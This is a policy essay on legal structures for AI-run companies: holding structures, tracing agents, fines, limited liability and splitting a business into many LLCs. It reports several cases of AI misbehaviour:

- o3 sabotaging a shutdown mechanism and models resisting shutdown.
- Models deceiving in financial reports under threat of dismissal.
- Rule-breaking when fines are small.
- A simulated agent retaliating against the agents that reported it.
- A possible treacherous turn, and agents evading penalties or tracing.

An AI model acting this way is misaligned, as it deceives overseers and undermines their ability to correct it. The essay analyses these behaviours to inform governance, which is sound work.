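In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) proposes a European structure with two companies. An AI runs the operating company, which makes contracts and holds assets. A holding company owns it, serves as its director, and can veto its decisions or shut it down. A human controls the holding company and has a legal duty to act in good faith. Brensing favors Cyprus or Malta, where one company can be another's director. The operating company would publish quarterly reports, keep tamper-resistant logs and undergo yearly audits. If it broke the criminal law, the AI would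 automatically lose control of the business.

The structure improves on an LLC whose owner pays no attention, because it makes a particular human responsible for stepping in. It is less convincing as a way to secure compensation. Brensing writes that the holding company bears ultimate liability, but limited liability normally protects a parent company too, and the human behind it would have a second layer of protection.

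Brensing considers the objection that this only moves responsibility around, and replies that victims would have a clear first defendant and that EU courts can pierce the corporate veil when owners use a company to evade their legal obligations. But veil piercing would not help the victims of an honest owner whose AI does more damage than the two companies can pay for. A personal guarantee from the human in charge would be a better answer.

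Parts of the design could also make that human slower to act. Brensing wants cooperation between humans and AI instead of human control, and the structure is meant to damage the humans' reputation and legal position if they shut the AI down arbitrarily or without explanation. Someone who suspects that the AI is misaligned might wait if they can't yet prove it. A pilot in Cyprus is still in development, so there is no evidence yet of how often the human would intervene.

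### What is an owner's name worth?

Even a perfect register might lead a victim to someone who is judgment-proof, meaning they own too little to pay court-ordered damages. Arbel and colleagues concede this, and add that the owner may be dead, abroad or hard to find. The registered owner could also be a nominee, someone paid to lend their name while another person makes the decisions. An A-corp's certificate would prove which company acted, but not that the human on record was in charge.

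The owner may also be another company, as could happen in Delaware's test program. A victim might then find only the name of a holding LLC whose founding document does not name its owners.

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was supposed to fill this gap by requiring most small companies to report their beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control them, to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit. The database was never open to the public, but police could use it to identify the people behind a chain of holding companies. *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn* (Randall, 2026) reports that the original rule covered about 32.6 million entities and that FinCEN had received roughly 10 million reports by December 2024.

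In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all domestic companies from reporting their beneficial owners, and in August 2026 it made the exemption permanent. FinCEN estimates that about 28,000 foreign companies still have to report. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains that these companies were formed abroad and are registered to do business in the United States, and that they do not have to report owners who are US persons. FinCEN also plans to delete the information it has already collected about US persons, which Randall expects to happen by February 2027.

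The attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued on October 27 to overturn the exemption and stop the deletion. In *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats*, Nguyen (2026) quotes Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, as saying that the change makes it harder for state investigators to trace money. Critics of the reporting rules found them expensive and needlessly complicated. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, domestic companies remain exempt for now but might have to report again if the states win.

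The exemption considerably weakens the case for existing wrappers. Brensing counts the 2021 act among the measures that partly addressed LoPucki's worries, but the act no longer addresses them for companies formed in the United States. An ordinary LLC can also make an AI agent harder to trace. A personal account with a model's developer leads to the person running the agent, but if a Wyoming LLC holds the account, the trail may stop at the LLC's registered agent. Investigators can ask a court to order the registered agent or the LLC's bank to disclose what it knows, but they may have to repeat this for every company in the chain.

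Argentina's bill has a similar weakness. It would require an automated company to put "Automatizada" in its name and pay for its agents' harm out of its own assets, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog). But it does not provide for digital keys or require the company to disclose its beneficial owners, so a victim might be unable to tell which company's agent was responsible.

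### Could agents be traceable without limited liability?

The A-corp's registry, certificate and disclosure rules do not depend on limited liability, so a legislature could adopt all three and leave the owners fully liable. It could also register the agents themselves, whether or not they act through a company.

In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes registering agents at three levels. The first gives an agent a unique identifier. The second, as Blycha and colleagues describe it, also records what the agent is for, who is responsible for deploying it, what data it may use and how autonomous it is. In return, the deployer gets certain legal protections. The third requires a surety bond, a third party's promise to pay if the deployer doesn't. A bond could provide money for victims without capping what the deployer owes. Blycha and colleagues propose their own register, which would tie each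 agent to an identified legal person and to the documents that define its authority. But that legal person could be an LLC, in which case victims would still have to find its owner.

Other schemes need no company. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a system in which a user proves that they are a real person, generates an identifier for the agent and records on a blockchain that the agent is theirs. The proof does not expose the user's identity, so a victim would still need some lawful way to uncover it. The identifier must also distinguish one agent from another. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that a digital fingerprint alone cannot do this, because agents built from the same release of a model share one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that expire and that the agent cannot pass on to another agent.

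Identifiers have the same weakness as A-corp certificates, since an agent that is breaking into a system has no reason to show one. Chocron and colleagues propose a method that does not need the agent's cooperation. An investigator puts something distinctive where the agent will read it, such as a made-up reference code in a support message. The company that hosts the model then searches its logs from around that time for the code and finds the account behind the agent. Someone trying to avoid detection could have software rewrite messages before the agent reads them. The investigator can then use features that the agent needs for its task, such as an unusual combination of topic and tone in a phone call. In tests on real agents, the simple codes were almost always enough when nobody was trying to evade them, and the subtler signals held up against attempts at evasion.

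This would have suited a case like Hugging Face's, where the agents were active for more than two days. It would be less useful after a quick attack, because the investigator has to reach the agent while it is still reading. It also does not cover models people run on their own machines, and the account it finds may belong to a shell company.

Most of these systems are new. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to tell whether identity schemes for agents would work at scale, partly because people may tamper with or bypass them.

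Unlike an identifier, a company can hold money for victims and still exists after the agents that caused the harm have disappeared, but neither advantage requires limited liability.

Governments require drivers to register their cars, and usually to insure them, without capping their liability in return. This works partly because the police can see a missing license plate. An unregistered AI agent is much harder to spot, so until that changes, a government might have to offer owners something for registering. It could try cheaper insurance or easier access to banking before offering limited liability.

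## Can the threat of losing money restrain the AI that runs the company?

Fines and damages restrain an ordinary company because shareholders lose money and managers may lose bonuses or jobs, which gives both a reason to prevent the next accident. An AI agent that runs a company has no salary or savings to lose. If the threat to the company's money could still restrain the agent, an inattentive owner would be less dangerous.

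Arbel and colleagues think the threat of losing money could restrain the AI that runs a company, and this is the most ambitious part of their case for the A-corp. In their view, finding the company's human owner is often not enough, because even a careful owner can't predict everything an agent will do, and checking every decision would defeat the purpose of using an agent. They imagine a legal system in which only Wal-Mart is liable when one of its employees goes on a murderous rampage. Wal-Mart can screen and supervise its staff, but the employee knows about the attack in advance and could easily prevent it. Arbel and colleagues want the law to act on AI agents directly, as actual law does on such an employee.

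### Thick identity

A penalty deters an agent only if it falls on whatever made the decision. Arbel and colleagues therefore want a "thick identity" that would sort AI systems into lasting units, each with stable, coherent goals.

They explain the problem with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Suppose Anna gets the blame for everything Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin values the other's success as much as her own, punishing one still achieves little, because the other can carry on for both. Anna might confess to Betty's crimes. The law would have to treat the twins as one agent if they were devoted to each other, but as two if they were indifferent.

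Nobody knows whether one copy of Claude would treat another copy's interests as its own. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the machine held their only copy. This suggests that some models treat a copy's survival as partly their own, but it is weak evidence for deciding whom to fine.

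The A-corp is meant to make it unnecessary to know whether the threat of losing money can restrain the AI that runs the company. The law would penalize the company, and the agents inside it would sort themselves into groups whose members share the same goals.

### How the company would discipline its agents

The argument has five steps:

1. An AI agent needs resources, above all computing power, to pursue almost any goal. Arbel and colleagues call this the "resource constraint thesis".
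2. The A-corp holds those resources, because agents cannot own anything themselves.
3. The agent in charge therefore guards the company's money and shares control only with agents that it expects to pursue the same goals.
4. Companies whose managers misjudge this lose their money and die out.
5. The surviving companies behave as if they had coherent goals, and take precautions because damages would leave them less to pursue those goals with.

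To illustrate the third step, Arbel and colleagues describe a Claude agent that controls an A-corp and has been told to book a flight to Istanbul. Another copy of Claude, told to book one to Copenhagen, asks for a share of control. The first agent can't tell whether the copy will cooperate, so it lets the copy only research cars to the airport. It would extend these permissions as it gained confidence. If the first agent handed over the main key and the copy spent everything on Copenhagen, the first agent would have no legal remedy, because the spending would legally count as a valid act of the company.

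The first step almost certainly holds for computing power, because software can't run without it. How much more an agent needs depends on its goals. The second step is a rule that legislators could enact. The other three are empirical predictions about how AI agents and markets will behave, and no A-corp exists to test them on.

The fourth step is weaker than it looks because markets eliminate companies that run out of money, not necessarily those that cause harm. A company that hides its wrongdoing well will outlast a careful competitor with higher costs. Damages offset this advantage only if victims usually notice the harm, trace it to the company and win in court. Each company that fails may also leave victims unpaid.

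Another difficulty is that the company's money ultimately belongs to its human owner. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an owner might take all the assets as dividends and close the company rather than let its AI spend them on the AI's own goals. They suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might instead pay its agents "salaries", meaning permission to use some of the company's assets as they like. The agent managing Delaware's proposed AIC would have no such claim on the company's assets.

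An agent that tries to make money for its owner has a reason to avoid damages even without a salary, because damages reduce profits. The threat of losing money therefore works best on an agent that is already pursuing the goal its owner gave it. A misaligned agent has reason to protect the company's money only if it can spend some of it on its own goal. Giving the agent its own budget would strengthen the deterrent, but it would also fund the misaligned goal.

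### Harari and Milei on bankruptcy

This question became a public dispute in June 2026, after Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promoted his government's bill in the Financial Times. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper on June 8. According to extracts in La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa* (2026), Harari argued that human chief executives fear bankruptcy as officers of a company, but as living beings they fear ten years in prison even more. The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) quotes him as saying that an AI chief executive "would be a purely corporate entity". Bankruptcy would be equivalent to its death, so the AI would presumably do anything to avoid bankruptcy.

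Milei answered Harari on June 18 in an official statement, Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He pointed out a tension between Harari's worry that AI would be reckless because nobody could imprison it and his belief that it would dread bankruptcy. If bankruptcy is death for an AI, Milei argued, it has more at stake than a human executive who risks only prison, so AI-run companies would probably be more risk averse than humans. He added that if these companies are riskier, victims have a greater need for assets to claim against, and that he would prefer "a net worth against which I can establish claim" to no protection.

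Both views could be right about the same agent at different times. While a company is healthy, its manager has a lot to lose by breaking the law. But if the company has $20,000 left and must pay $50,000 by Friday, a fraud that might bring in $100,000 becomes attractive, because the company will fail without it and a court can take no more than the company has. Human managers face the same temptation, but they can still go to prison. Harari's point about prison is therefore strongest when a company is about to fail.

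*Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, an essay by soniafpearson on whether making AI agents hold assets would improve their behavior, makes a related argument. An agent that is fined can still operate within the legal system, so it has a reason to keep obeying the law, whereas an agent that expects to be shut down has nothing left to lose. This favors fines that a company can survive, although such fines may be far smaller than the harm the company caused.

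Bankruptcy ends a company without killing the AI that runs it, although Harari and Milei also both assume that the AI would die. If Andon Market went bankrupt, the Claude models behind Luna would still serve millions of other users, and Andon Labs could give Luna's instructions and records to a new shop the next day. An agent would treat bankruptcy as death only if its goals were tied to that company.

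Milei's argument about assets doesn't depend on the AI's psychology, because money in an account can pay a victim whether or not the fear of losing it influenced the agent. But it is usually wrong to compare those assets with "no protection", because without the company the victim could often sue the deployer.

Milei's argument is stronger when no deployer can be found. Leibo and colleagues describe an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and causes harm years after its owner has died. They compare it to a ship. When a shipowner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim. A court could similarly seize an ownerless agent's operating capital. Ships are easier targets, though, because they are valuable, have to enter ports and can't copy themselves.

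### How an agent could avoid the penalty

Suppose the AI-run parts dealer that wiped a factory's systems has lost in court and owes $10 million but has only $500,000. The agent that ran it could start again in a new company with the same software and suppliers and no debts. For soniafpearson, this is an instance of the "incidence problem", the gap between the thing that decides and the thing the law holds accountable. An agent could also divide its business among many companies from the start, so that a judgment against one would take only a fraction of its resources. Or it could leak its digital key, after which a signature would no longer show who had acted.

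Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each company to discourage this. Dividing a business into many companies also makes it harder to run, and they note that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But soniafpearson replies that an agent with little internal organization might find that less of a burden. The A-corp's ownership rule is a better defense, since an agent can't start a new A-corp without a human to own it. However, an owner who has just lost a business to a lawsuit might willingly own the new one, and so might a paid nominee.

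An agent could also copy itself outside any company. Arbel and colleagues compare a stolen copy of a model to DNA in a test tube, because it can do nothing without computing power. Sellers of computing power would prefer customers they can sue, but a copy, like any other unregistered agent, would not need to rent computing power if it ran on hacked machines or a supporter's hardware.

Some agents would have no reason to flee because the penalty would never matter to them. A lawsuit can take years, and an agent created for one afternoon's work will have stopped running before it ends. Even long-running agents differ in how much weight they give the future. In the pricing experiments of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), patient agents kept prices 22 percent above the competitive level when they ran on DeepSeek-R1 and 57 percent above it on a newer closed model, while short-sighted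 agents undercut each other, which was good for customers. But an agent that ignores future profits will presumably ignore future damages too.

The company's other agents cannot see its finances. The models in the known incidents were mostly trying to finish narrow tasks, such as solving a cybersecurity exercise. A subordinate agent assigned only to find a price list may never consider what a break-in would cost the company. The managing agent would have to restrict it, so the problem of supervision would pass from the owner to another AI.

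An agent might also behave well only until it can safely stop, which AI safety researchers call a treacherous turn. Arbel and colleagues make three replies:

- A-corps would lead agents to build up wealth where courts can see and seize it.
- A lawful way to pursue their goals would make rebellion less attractive to them.
- Other A-corps that profit from a stable legal order would have reason to help stop a rogue.

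These sanctions could delay a treacherous turn, and a delay would be valuable. But an agent that obeys only because of sanctions has no reason to continue once it can evade them, and the wealth it gathers in the meantime would help it do so. Its good record would also persuade people to trust it with more. Enforcement might even make the problem worse over time, much as antibiotics breed resistant bacteria. As soniafpearson points out, if the authorities shut down the agents they catch, the agents best at avoiding detection are left to copy themselves.

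Even an agent with none of these faults would take too little care when it could cause more harm than its company can pay for. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose the parts dealer, before the disaster, has a 5 percent chance of causing $10 million of harm, and a $40,000 security review would remove the risk. The review is worth buying because it prevents an expected $500,000 of harm. But the company can lose only the $500,000 it owns, so its own expected loss is 5 percent of that, or $25,000, and a manager that maximizes profit will skip the review. A larger fine would change nothing, because the company couldn't pay it. The company would need more than $800,000 at stake for the review to be worthwhile to it. The agent is doing what its owner asked, and a more capable agent would make the same choice more reliably.

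### What experiments show about fines

No published experiment seems to have tested whether an AI managing a real company becomes more careful when the company might have to pay damages. The closest evidence, from simulations published in 2026, is mixed.

The most encouraging result is in *Institutional AI* (2026), which put AI agents in a simulated market where they could collude by restricting production. The researchers graded collusion in tiers, with higher tiers being worse, and ran each version of the market 90 times. The median tier was 3.5 with no rules, 3.0 when the agents received written principles against collusion, and 2.0 under a system of enforced rules that included fines. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the fines from that of the rest of the enforcement system.

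Fines can also backfire. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation required the company to use certified suppliers, but the cheapest one charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified supplier charged $2,800. Google's Gemini 3 Flash complied every time when the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty. Its compliance fell to 34 percent when the instructions added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, it returned to 100 percent.

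The small fine exactly equals the extra cost of obeying, so any chance of escaping an audit makes breaking the law cheaper on average. Gemini responded to this incentive much as Arbel and colleagues predict a competent agent would, but it had already been obeying the rule without any incentive. The fine led it to treat breaking the rule as something it could pay for. Five of the twelve models complied every time, with or without the small fine. But when the instructions only mentioned that the regulation existed, information about weak enforcement lowered compliance in half the models.

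News that a similar company had been fined sometimes had a large effect. Under weak enforcement, it raised compliance by xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast from 8 percent to 92 percent. An employee's urgent deadline lowered every model's compliance, to 9 percent or less when enforcement was weak and nothing else in the instructions required obeying the law. Okamoto and colleagues ran each combination only 25 times, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The assistant was also spending an employer's money on a single purchase, whereas an AI manager would face the consequences of its decisions.

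*Business Arena* (2026), which comes closer to running a business, has AI agents trade in a simulated marketplace and fines them heavily for trading without the required approvals. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 incurred no fines. MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines, and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17.4 violations and $39,650. The weaker models evidently did not learn much from being fined. The stronger ones might have followed the rules without the fines, so their clean record is not evidence that the fines deterred them.

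In *Guardrails Between Agents* (November 2026), Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin studied what agents do after being punished. They simulated a town of ten agents that could work, vote and make laws, but also punch, intimidate, steal and set fire to buildings. In one version, victims and witnesses could report a crime from anywhere, and a proven report brought an immediate sanction. Half the time, the sanctioned agent committed another crime within about one simulated hour. Offenders also targeted the agents that had reported them.

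One agent, Anchor, was responsible for nearly all of this and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Its instructions told it to "manufacture productive conflict", and it treated being reported as more conflict. Anchor is a fair model of an agent whose goal has nothing to do with money, but a poor guide to agents in general. In an earlier version of the town, the other nine agents committed 39 crimes with no enforcement, 18 when reports depended on witnesses, and 9 when a signed record could prove every report. The drop may reflect deterrence, but victims reported few crimes in that version, results varied widely between runs, and all the agents used the same Grok model.

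Threatening an agent's survival may be worse than fining it. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), four models played a financial manager and were told that continued losses would lead to their dismissal. All four reported the company's results correctly in two profitable years, but when losses followed, the researchers found deceptive reports. Harari predicted this behavior, although comparing profitable years with unprofitable ones can't by itself show that the threat of dismissal caused the deception.

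The effects of rewards are no more predictable. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) tested GPT-6 and Claude models as auditors while a superior or a client's finance chief pressed them to change an estimate. The models gave way in 52 of 1,484 trials when the request hinted at a promotion or a job, compared with 194 of 1,484 when it came with a neutral sentence. They appear to have treated the offer as a threat to their independence. That is admirable in an auditor, but it suggests the salaries Arbel and colleagues have in mind might not motivate agents as they motivate people.

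Current models react to penalties, but their reactions depend heavily on the model and the wording, and in several cases their training seems to matter more than the money. The risk of losing the company's assets might make an already well-behaved AI manager somewhat more careful, but it is a weak restraint on a misaligned one.

Some sanctions don't require the agent to value money. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists several, including cutting off an agent's communication channels, shared memory or access to particular tools. In the simulated town, a rule that blocked criminal actions before they took effect kept crimes at zero in every run, even with Anchor present. In an AI-run company, the owner or the firm that hosts the model will usually have to set up and maintain such controls.

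## How does limited liability change an owner's reasons to supervise an agent?

Controls like these take the owner's time or money. One reason to use them is the fear of having to compensate the agent's victims, and limited liability caps that loss. Arbel and colleagues, who favor limited liability for the owners of A-corps, cite a 1985 article in which Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel observe that investors with capped losses "spend less to protect their positions". In a large company this is mostly an advantage, since thousands of shareholders would waste effort if each monitored the managers. But if an AI agent manages the company and one person owns it, that person's effort may be the only human oversight.

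Limited liability creates what economists call moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else bears part of the loss. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that this is already a problem in company law, and that extending similar protection to AI would make it worse. That is probably right, but the size of the effect depends on how much harm the agent could do and how much the owner has to lose, and it is zero for small harms.

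### What an owner with capped losses will pay for

The standard model comes from Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone who might cause an accident chooses a level of care, *x*, measured by what it costs. More care makes an accident less likely, although each extra dollar helps less than the one before. If *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that level of care and *H* is the harm it would do, the best level of care for society is the one that minimizes

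*x* + *p*(*x*) × *H*

which is the cost of the care plus the expected harm. Now suppose the most the owner can lose is *A*. An owner who thinks only about money will minimize

*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*H*, *A*)

where min(*H*, *A*) means whichever of the two is smaller. In Shavell's illustration, a person with $30,000 treats an accident that leads to $100,000 of liability exactly like one that leads to $30,000.

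If the company has enough money to pay for the harm, the two formulas give the same result. The owner of a company with $500,000 therefore has as much financial reason to prevent a $20,000 mistake as an owner without limited liability would. For harm above $500,000, the owner's loss stays at $500,000, so the owner has no more financial reason to prevent a $10 billion disaster than a $10 million one.

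The AI-run parts dealer described earlier has $500,000, and its agent might wipe a factory's systems and cause $10 million of harm. Suppose the chance of this is 2 percent a year without monitoring, and that spending $30,000 a year on monitoring would cut it to 0.5 percent. (These figures are illustrative, and a real owner would have to guess them.) Monitoring would prevent an expected $150,000 of harm a year, which is 1.5 percent of $10 million and far more than monitoring costs. But the owner can lose only the $500,000, so monitoring would save the owner 1.5 percent of that, or $7,500 a year. The owner would be $22,500 a year better off without monitoring, and would need $2 million at stake to break even on it.

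Owners can also buy a little monitoring instead of all or none. If every $15,000 spent on monitoring halves the chance of the disaster, which fits the figures above, these are the amounts that would minimize the owner's costs:

| Owner's stake | Yearly spending on monitoring | Remaining yearly chance of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500,000 | Nothing | 2% |
| $1 million | Nothing | 2% |
| $2 million | $13,300 | 1.1% |
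| $5 million | $33,100 | 0.4% |
| $10 million | $48,100 | 0.2% |

Shavell proved that this pattern holds generally when injurers have to pay for any accident they cause, whether or not they were careless. Below a certain level of assets they take no care, and above it their care increases with their assets. So a company with $1 million in the bank may be no safer than one with $500,000, because both may fall below that level, though its victims will collect more.

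Capped losses also affect whether people run a risky agent at all. In Shavell's example, an electric utility builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of harm because the utility has only $100 million to lose. Without monitoring, the parts dealer's owner expects to lose $10,000 a year to accidents, so an agent that earns $20,000 a year looks worth running, although it causes $200,000 a year in expected harm. Even with monitoring, the total cost to society would be $80,000 a year, so nobody should run this agent unless it earns more than that.

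Some owners have little financial reason to monitor an agent even without limited liability. Someone with $300,000 who runs the same agent in their own name also has far less than $2 million to lose. Monitoring would save them $4,500 a year, or $300 if they used an LLC with $20,000 in it, so they have no financial reason to pay $30,000 for it in either case. They might still be more careful in their own name, because losing a home is worse than losing its monetary value. A firm with $50 million would have to pay the whole $10 million if it ran the agent in its own name, so it would buy the monitoring, but it would not if it put the agent in a subsidiary with $500,000. Limited liability therefore weakens the incentive most for owners who could have paid for the harm, and these owners are also more likely to have staff who could supervise the agent.

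### When spending on care is cheap

Shavell assumed that care takes effort but does not use up the money available to pay victims, as when an owner spends evenings reading the agent's logs. *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard, 1990) found that when care costs money, someone who might go bankrupt can take too much care as well as too little.

Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, explain why a company with limited wealth might spend more on care than is good for society. A dollar spent on care is a dollar the company can no longer lose in an accident. If an accident happens, which has probability *p*(*x*), the company would have lost that dollar anyway, so the dollar of care costs it only 1 − *p*(*x*) on average. If an accident is 60 percent likely, a dollar of care costs the company 40 cents.

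For the parts dealer, a dollar of care costs at least 98 cents. If the company pays the $30,000 for monitoring out of its own $500,000, the owner's expected cost with monitoring falls from $32,500 to $32,350, and the stake needed to break even falls from $2 million to $1.99 million. Trout (2025) concludes more generally in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that Beard's effect does little to offset the judgment-proof problem for rare catastrophes. The effect might matter for an agent that causes harm every few months.

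Trout adds that the effect applies only to care that makes an accident less likely, not less severe. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2006) also point out in *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution?* that people who might become insolvent have a reason to favor precautions that make accidents less likely, because these make liability less likely too.

For AI agents, the neglect of severity is the more worrying effect. Suppose an alarm would let the owner stop a break-in after an hour, reducing the harm from $10 million to $1 million. The company would lose its $500,000 either way, so the alarm would be worth nothing to the owner. Much of human oversight consists of noticing that an agent has gone wrong and stopping it before it does more damage, but the owner saves no money by acting quickly once the damage exceeds the company's assets.

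### How likely does personal liability have to be?

We have assumed so far that the owner can lose only what is in the company. But a court sometimes makes an owner pay more, for example because the owner was negligent. Let *q* be the chance that, after the disaster, an owner who did not monitor the agent has to pay the remaining $9.5 million and is able to. We assume for now that an owner who did monitor it can still lose only what is in the company.

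Without monitoring, the owner's expected loss is 2 percent of ($500,000 + *q* × $9.5 million), or $10,000 + *q* × $190,000. With monitoring, the owner pays $30,000 and still has a 0.5 percent chance of losing $500,000, for an expected cost of $32,500. Monitoring is therefore cheaper when *q* exceeds $22,500 ÷ $190,000, or about 12 percent.

A one-in-eight chance of personal liability encourages this monitoring slightly more than raising the company's capital from $500,000 to $2 million, because an owner can escape the liability by monitoring. Shavell found more generally that incentives are stronger under a negligence rule, where proper care removes liability, than under strict liability, where care only makes liability less likely. If courts instead held owners personally liable with probability *q* whether or not they had monitored the agent, *q* would have to reach about 16 percent to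 match the effect of the capital increase.

However, 12 percent may be hard to reach. The victim has to trace the agent to the company, find the owner, prove the owner's negligence and collect the money. If the victim has a 60 percent chance of succeeding at each step, *q* is only 13 percent.

Collecting the money is a serious obstacle. An owner with $1 million outside the company cannot pay $9.5 million, so even certain liability would add only $20,000 (2 percent of $1 million) to the expected cost of not monitoring, less than the $22,500 needed to make monitoring worthwhile. Owners with less than about $1.1 million of their own would skip the monitoring even if they were certain a court would hold them liable for everything. So would an owner that is itself a company with almost no assets, and Delaware's test program might allow such owners.

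The assumption that monitoring protects an owner from liability may also be wrong. As in the Ooki case, getting involved can itself expose people to personal liability, which gives owners a reason to spend less time reading logs. In the extreme case, where only involved owners face personal liability, the threat of it would discourage monitoring. A rule meant to encourage supervision has to make monitoring reduce an owner's risk of liability.

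### Twenty companies instead of one

The owner also decides how much money to leave in the company, and can withdraw profits as they come in or have the company borrow. *Strategic judgment proofing*, a 2006 article on how entrepreneurs shield assets from victims, considers an entrepreneur who finances the business with secured debt. The lender then has a claim on the assets ahead of anyone the business injures. The entrepreneur borrows more than is good for society and takes less care as a result. If $400,000 of the parts dealer's $500,000 came from a secured loan, the owner would have only $100,000 to lose, and monitoring would save the owner $1,500 a year.

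A newer worry is that an owner could split the business among many companies with very little capital in each. Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, posted a paper in November 2026 on the economics of giving AI systems legal personhood, which he treats as a grant of limited liability and separate assets. The abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), lists three features that distinguish AI entities from ordinary firms. The first is that creating an AI entity costs almost nothing, so owners can divide their activity in this way.

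Suppose the parts dealer's owner divides the business among 20 companies, with $25,000 and one twentieth of the risk in each. The total chance of a disaster is still 2 percent a year, and spending $30,000 on monitoring across all the companies still cuts it to 0.5 percent, but a disaster now bankrupts only one company.

| Number of companies | Cash in each | What monitoring saves the owner each year | Most the company can pay the victim |
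| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $500,000 | $7,500 | $500,000 |
| 5 | $100,000 | $1,500 | $100,000 |
| 20 | $25,000 | $375 | $25,000 |

A rule that required $500,000 in capital for a business of this size, divided among the companies in proportion to their activity, would not prevent this, because the owner has put in as much capital as before. Zucca notes that an owner does not need to divide the business very finely, since "even entities of a few units preserve most of the liability shield". Dividing it into five companies reduces what the owner could lose in a disaster by four fifths.

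Calculating from the fees gives a similar number of companies. According to Northwest Registered Agent's *Delaware LLC Cost*, Delaware charges $110 to form an LLC and $300 a year after that. An owner who does not monitor expects to lose $10,000 a year with one company, or $10,000 divided by *n* with *n* companies, but pays $300 a year for each. The total is lowest with about six companies. An AIC would require a committee's approval and cost $1,000 a year, and at that fee the total is lowest with three. Bookkeeping costs would lower both numbers, while a more dangerous agent or a richer company would raise them.

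Forming a company is also quick. The Delaware Division of Corporations says it can process virtually all filings in as little as 30 minutes. The state registered 334,461 new companies and other entities in 2025, according to the division's *2025 Annual Report*, so another 20 would be unlikely to attract notice.

Several firms now sell company formation to people who use AI agents. On May 28, 2026, the business banking service Meow launched a product that lets an AI agent form a company and open its bank account in a single conversation, as Arvanaghi (2026) describes in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*. In June, doola (2026) announced software that lets any platform or AI agent request a US company for a user. Naive's *Introducing /formation* advertises an LLC formed this way for $249.

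Meow also recommends the kind of splitting that worries Zucca. Crawford (2026), in *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC*, advises most people who run two or more agents in their business to give each its own LLC, with a parent company on top that collects the revenue. The post offers three reasons:

- The accounts are easier to keep.
- A customer who sues over one agent's mistake can normally reach only that LLC's assets.
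- A hacked or malfunctioning agent can spend only the money in its own LLC's bank account.

This is a sales pitch, so it shows what people can buy but not how many have bought it. Crawford gives some sensible caveats, including that a court may disregard the separate companies if the owner mixes their money, and that somebody with a single agent doesn't need more than one LLC. The structure isn't sinister in itself, since founders who own several online shops often put each one in its own LLC.

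The last of the three reasons is a safety benefit, because it limits what a misaligned agent can do with its owner's money. But the owner could get much the same protection from separate bank accounts and spending limits within one company. The LLC structure also doesn't protect a factory whose systems the agent wipes. Sending the revenue up to the parent company keeps each LLC's assets small, which reduces the owner's incentive to supervise the agent.

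Arbel and colleagues doubted that businesses would divide themselves like this, because AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries. Crawford argues that small businesses did not do it before because forming an LLC used to take weeks and cost a significant amount of money. If AI agents can handle the formation and bookkeeping, AT&T's past behavior is a poor guide to what businesses will do.

Splitting into several companies protects an owner much less against personal liability, because the owner's own negligence is the same however many companies there are, though the additional companies might make the owner harder to find. With 20 companies, *q* has to exceed about 15 percent for monitoring to be worth its cost to the owner, compared with 12 percent for one company.

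### When one fault hits every company

Zucca's second problem is that many companies may run on the same AI model, so a single defect could cause harm at all of them at once. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on people's own computers and can read their email and execute commands, shows how quickly one piece of software can spread. It took off among developers in late January 2026 and had more than 260,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by March, according to Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*. Stars are closer to bookmarks than to installations, but if even a fraction of them represent installations, many agents share the same flaws.

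Suppose 1,000 parts dealers each have a 1 percent chance a year of causing $10 million of harm. If their accidents are unrelated, there will be about ten a year. Each dealer could pay $100,000 a year into a common fund, which would cover the harm in a typical year. If a single fault causes all the accidents, the harm still averages $100 million a year, but there may be none for decades and then $10 billion at once. The fund would almost certainly be too small, and the dealers' own $500 million would cover only a twentieth of the harm.

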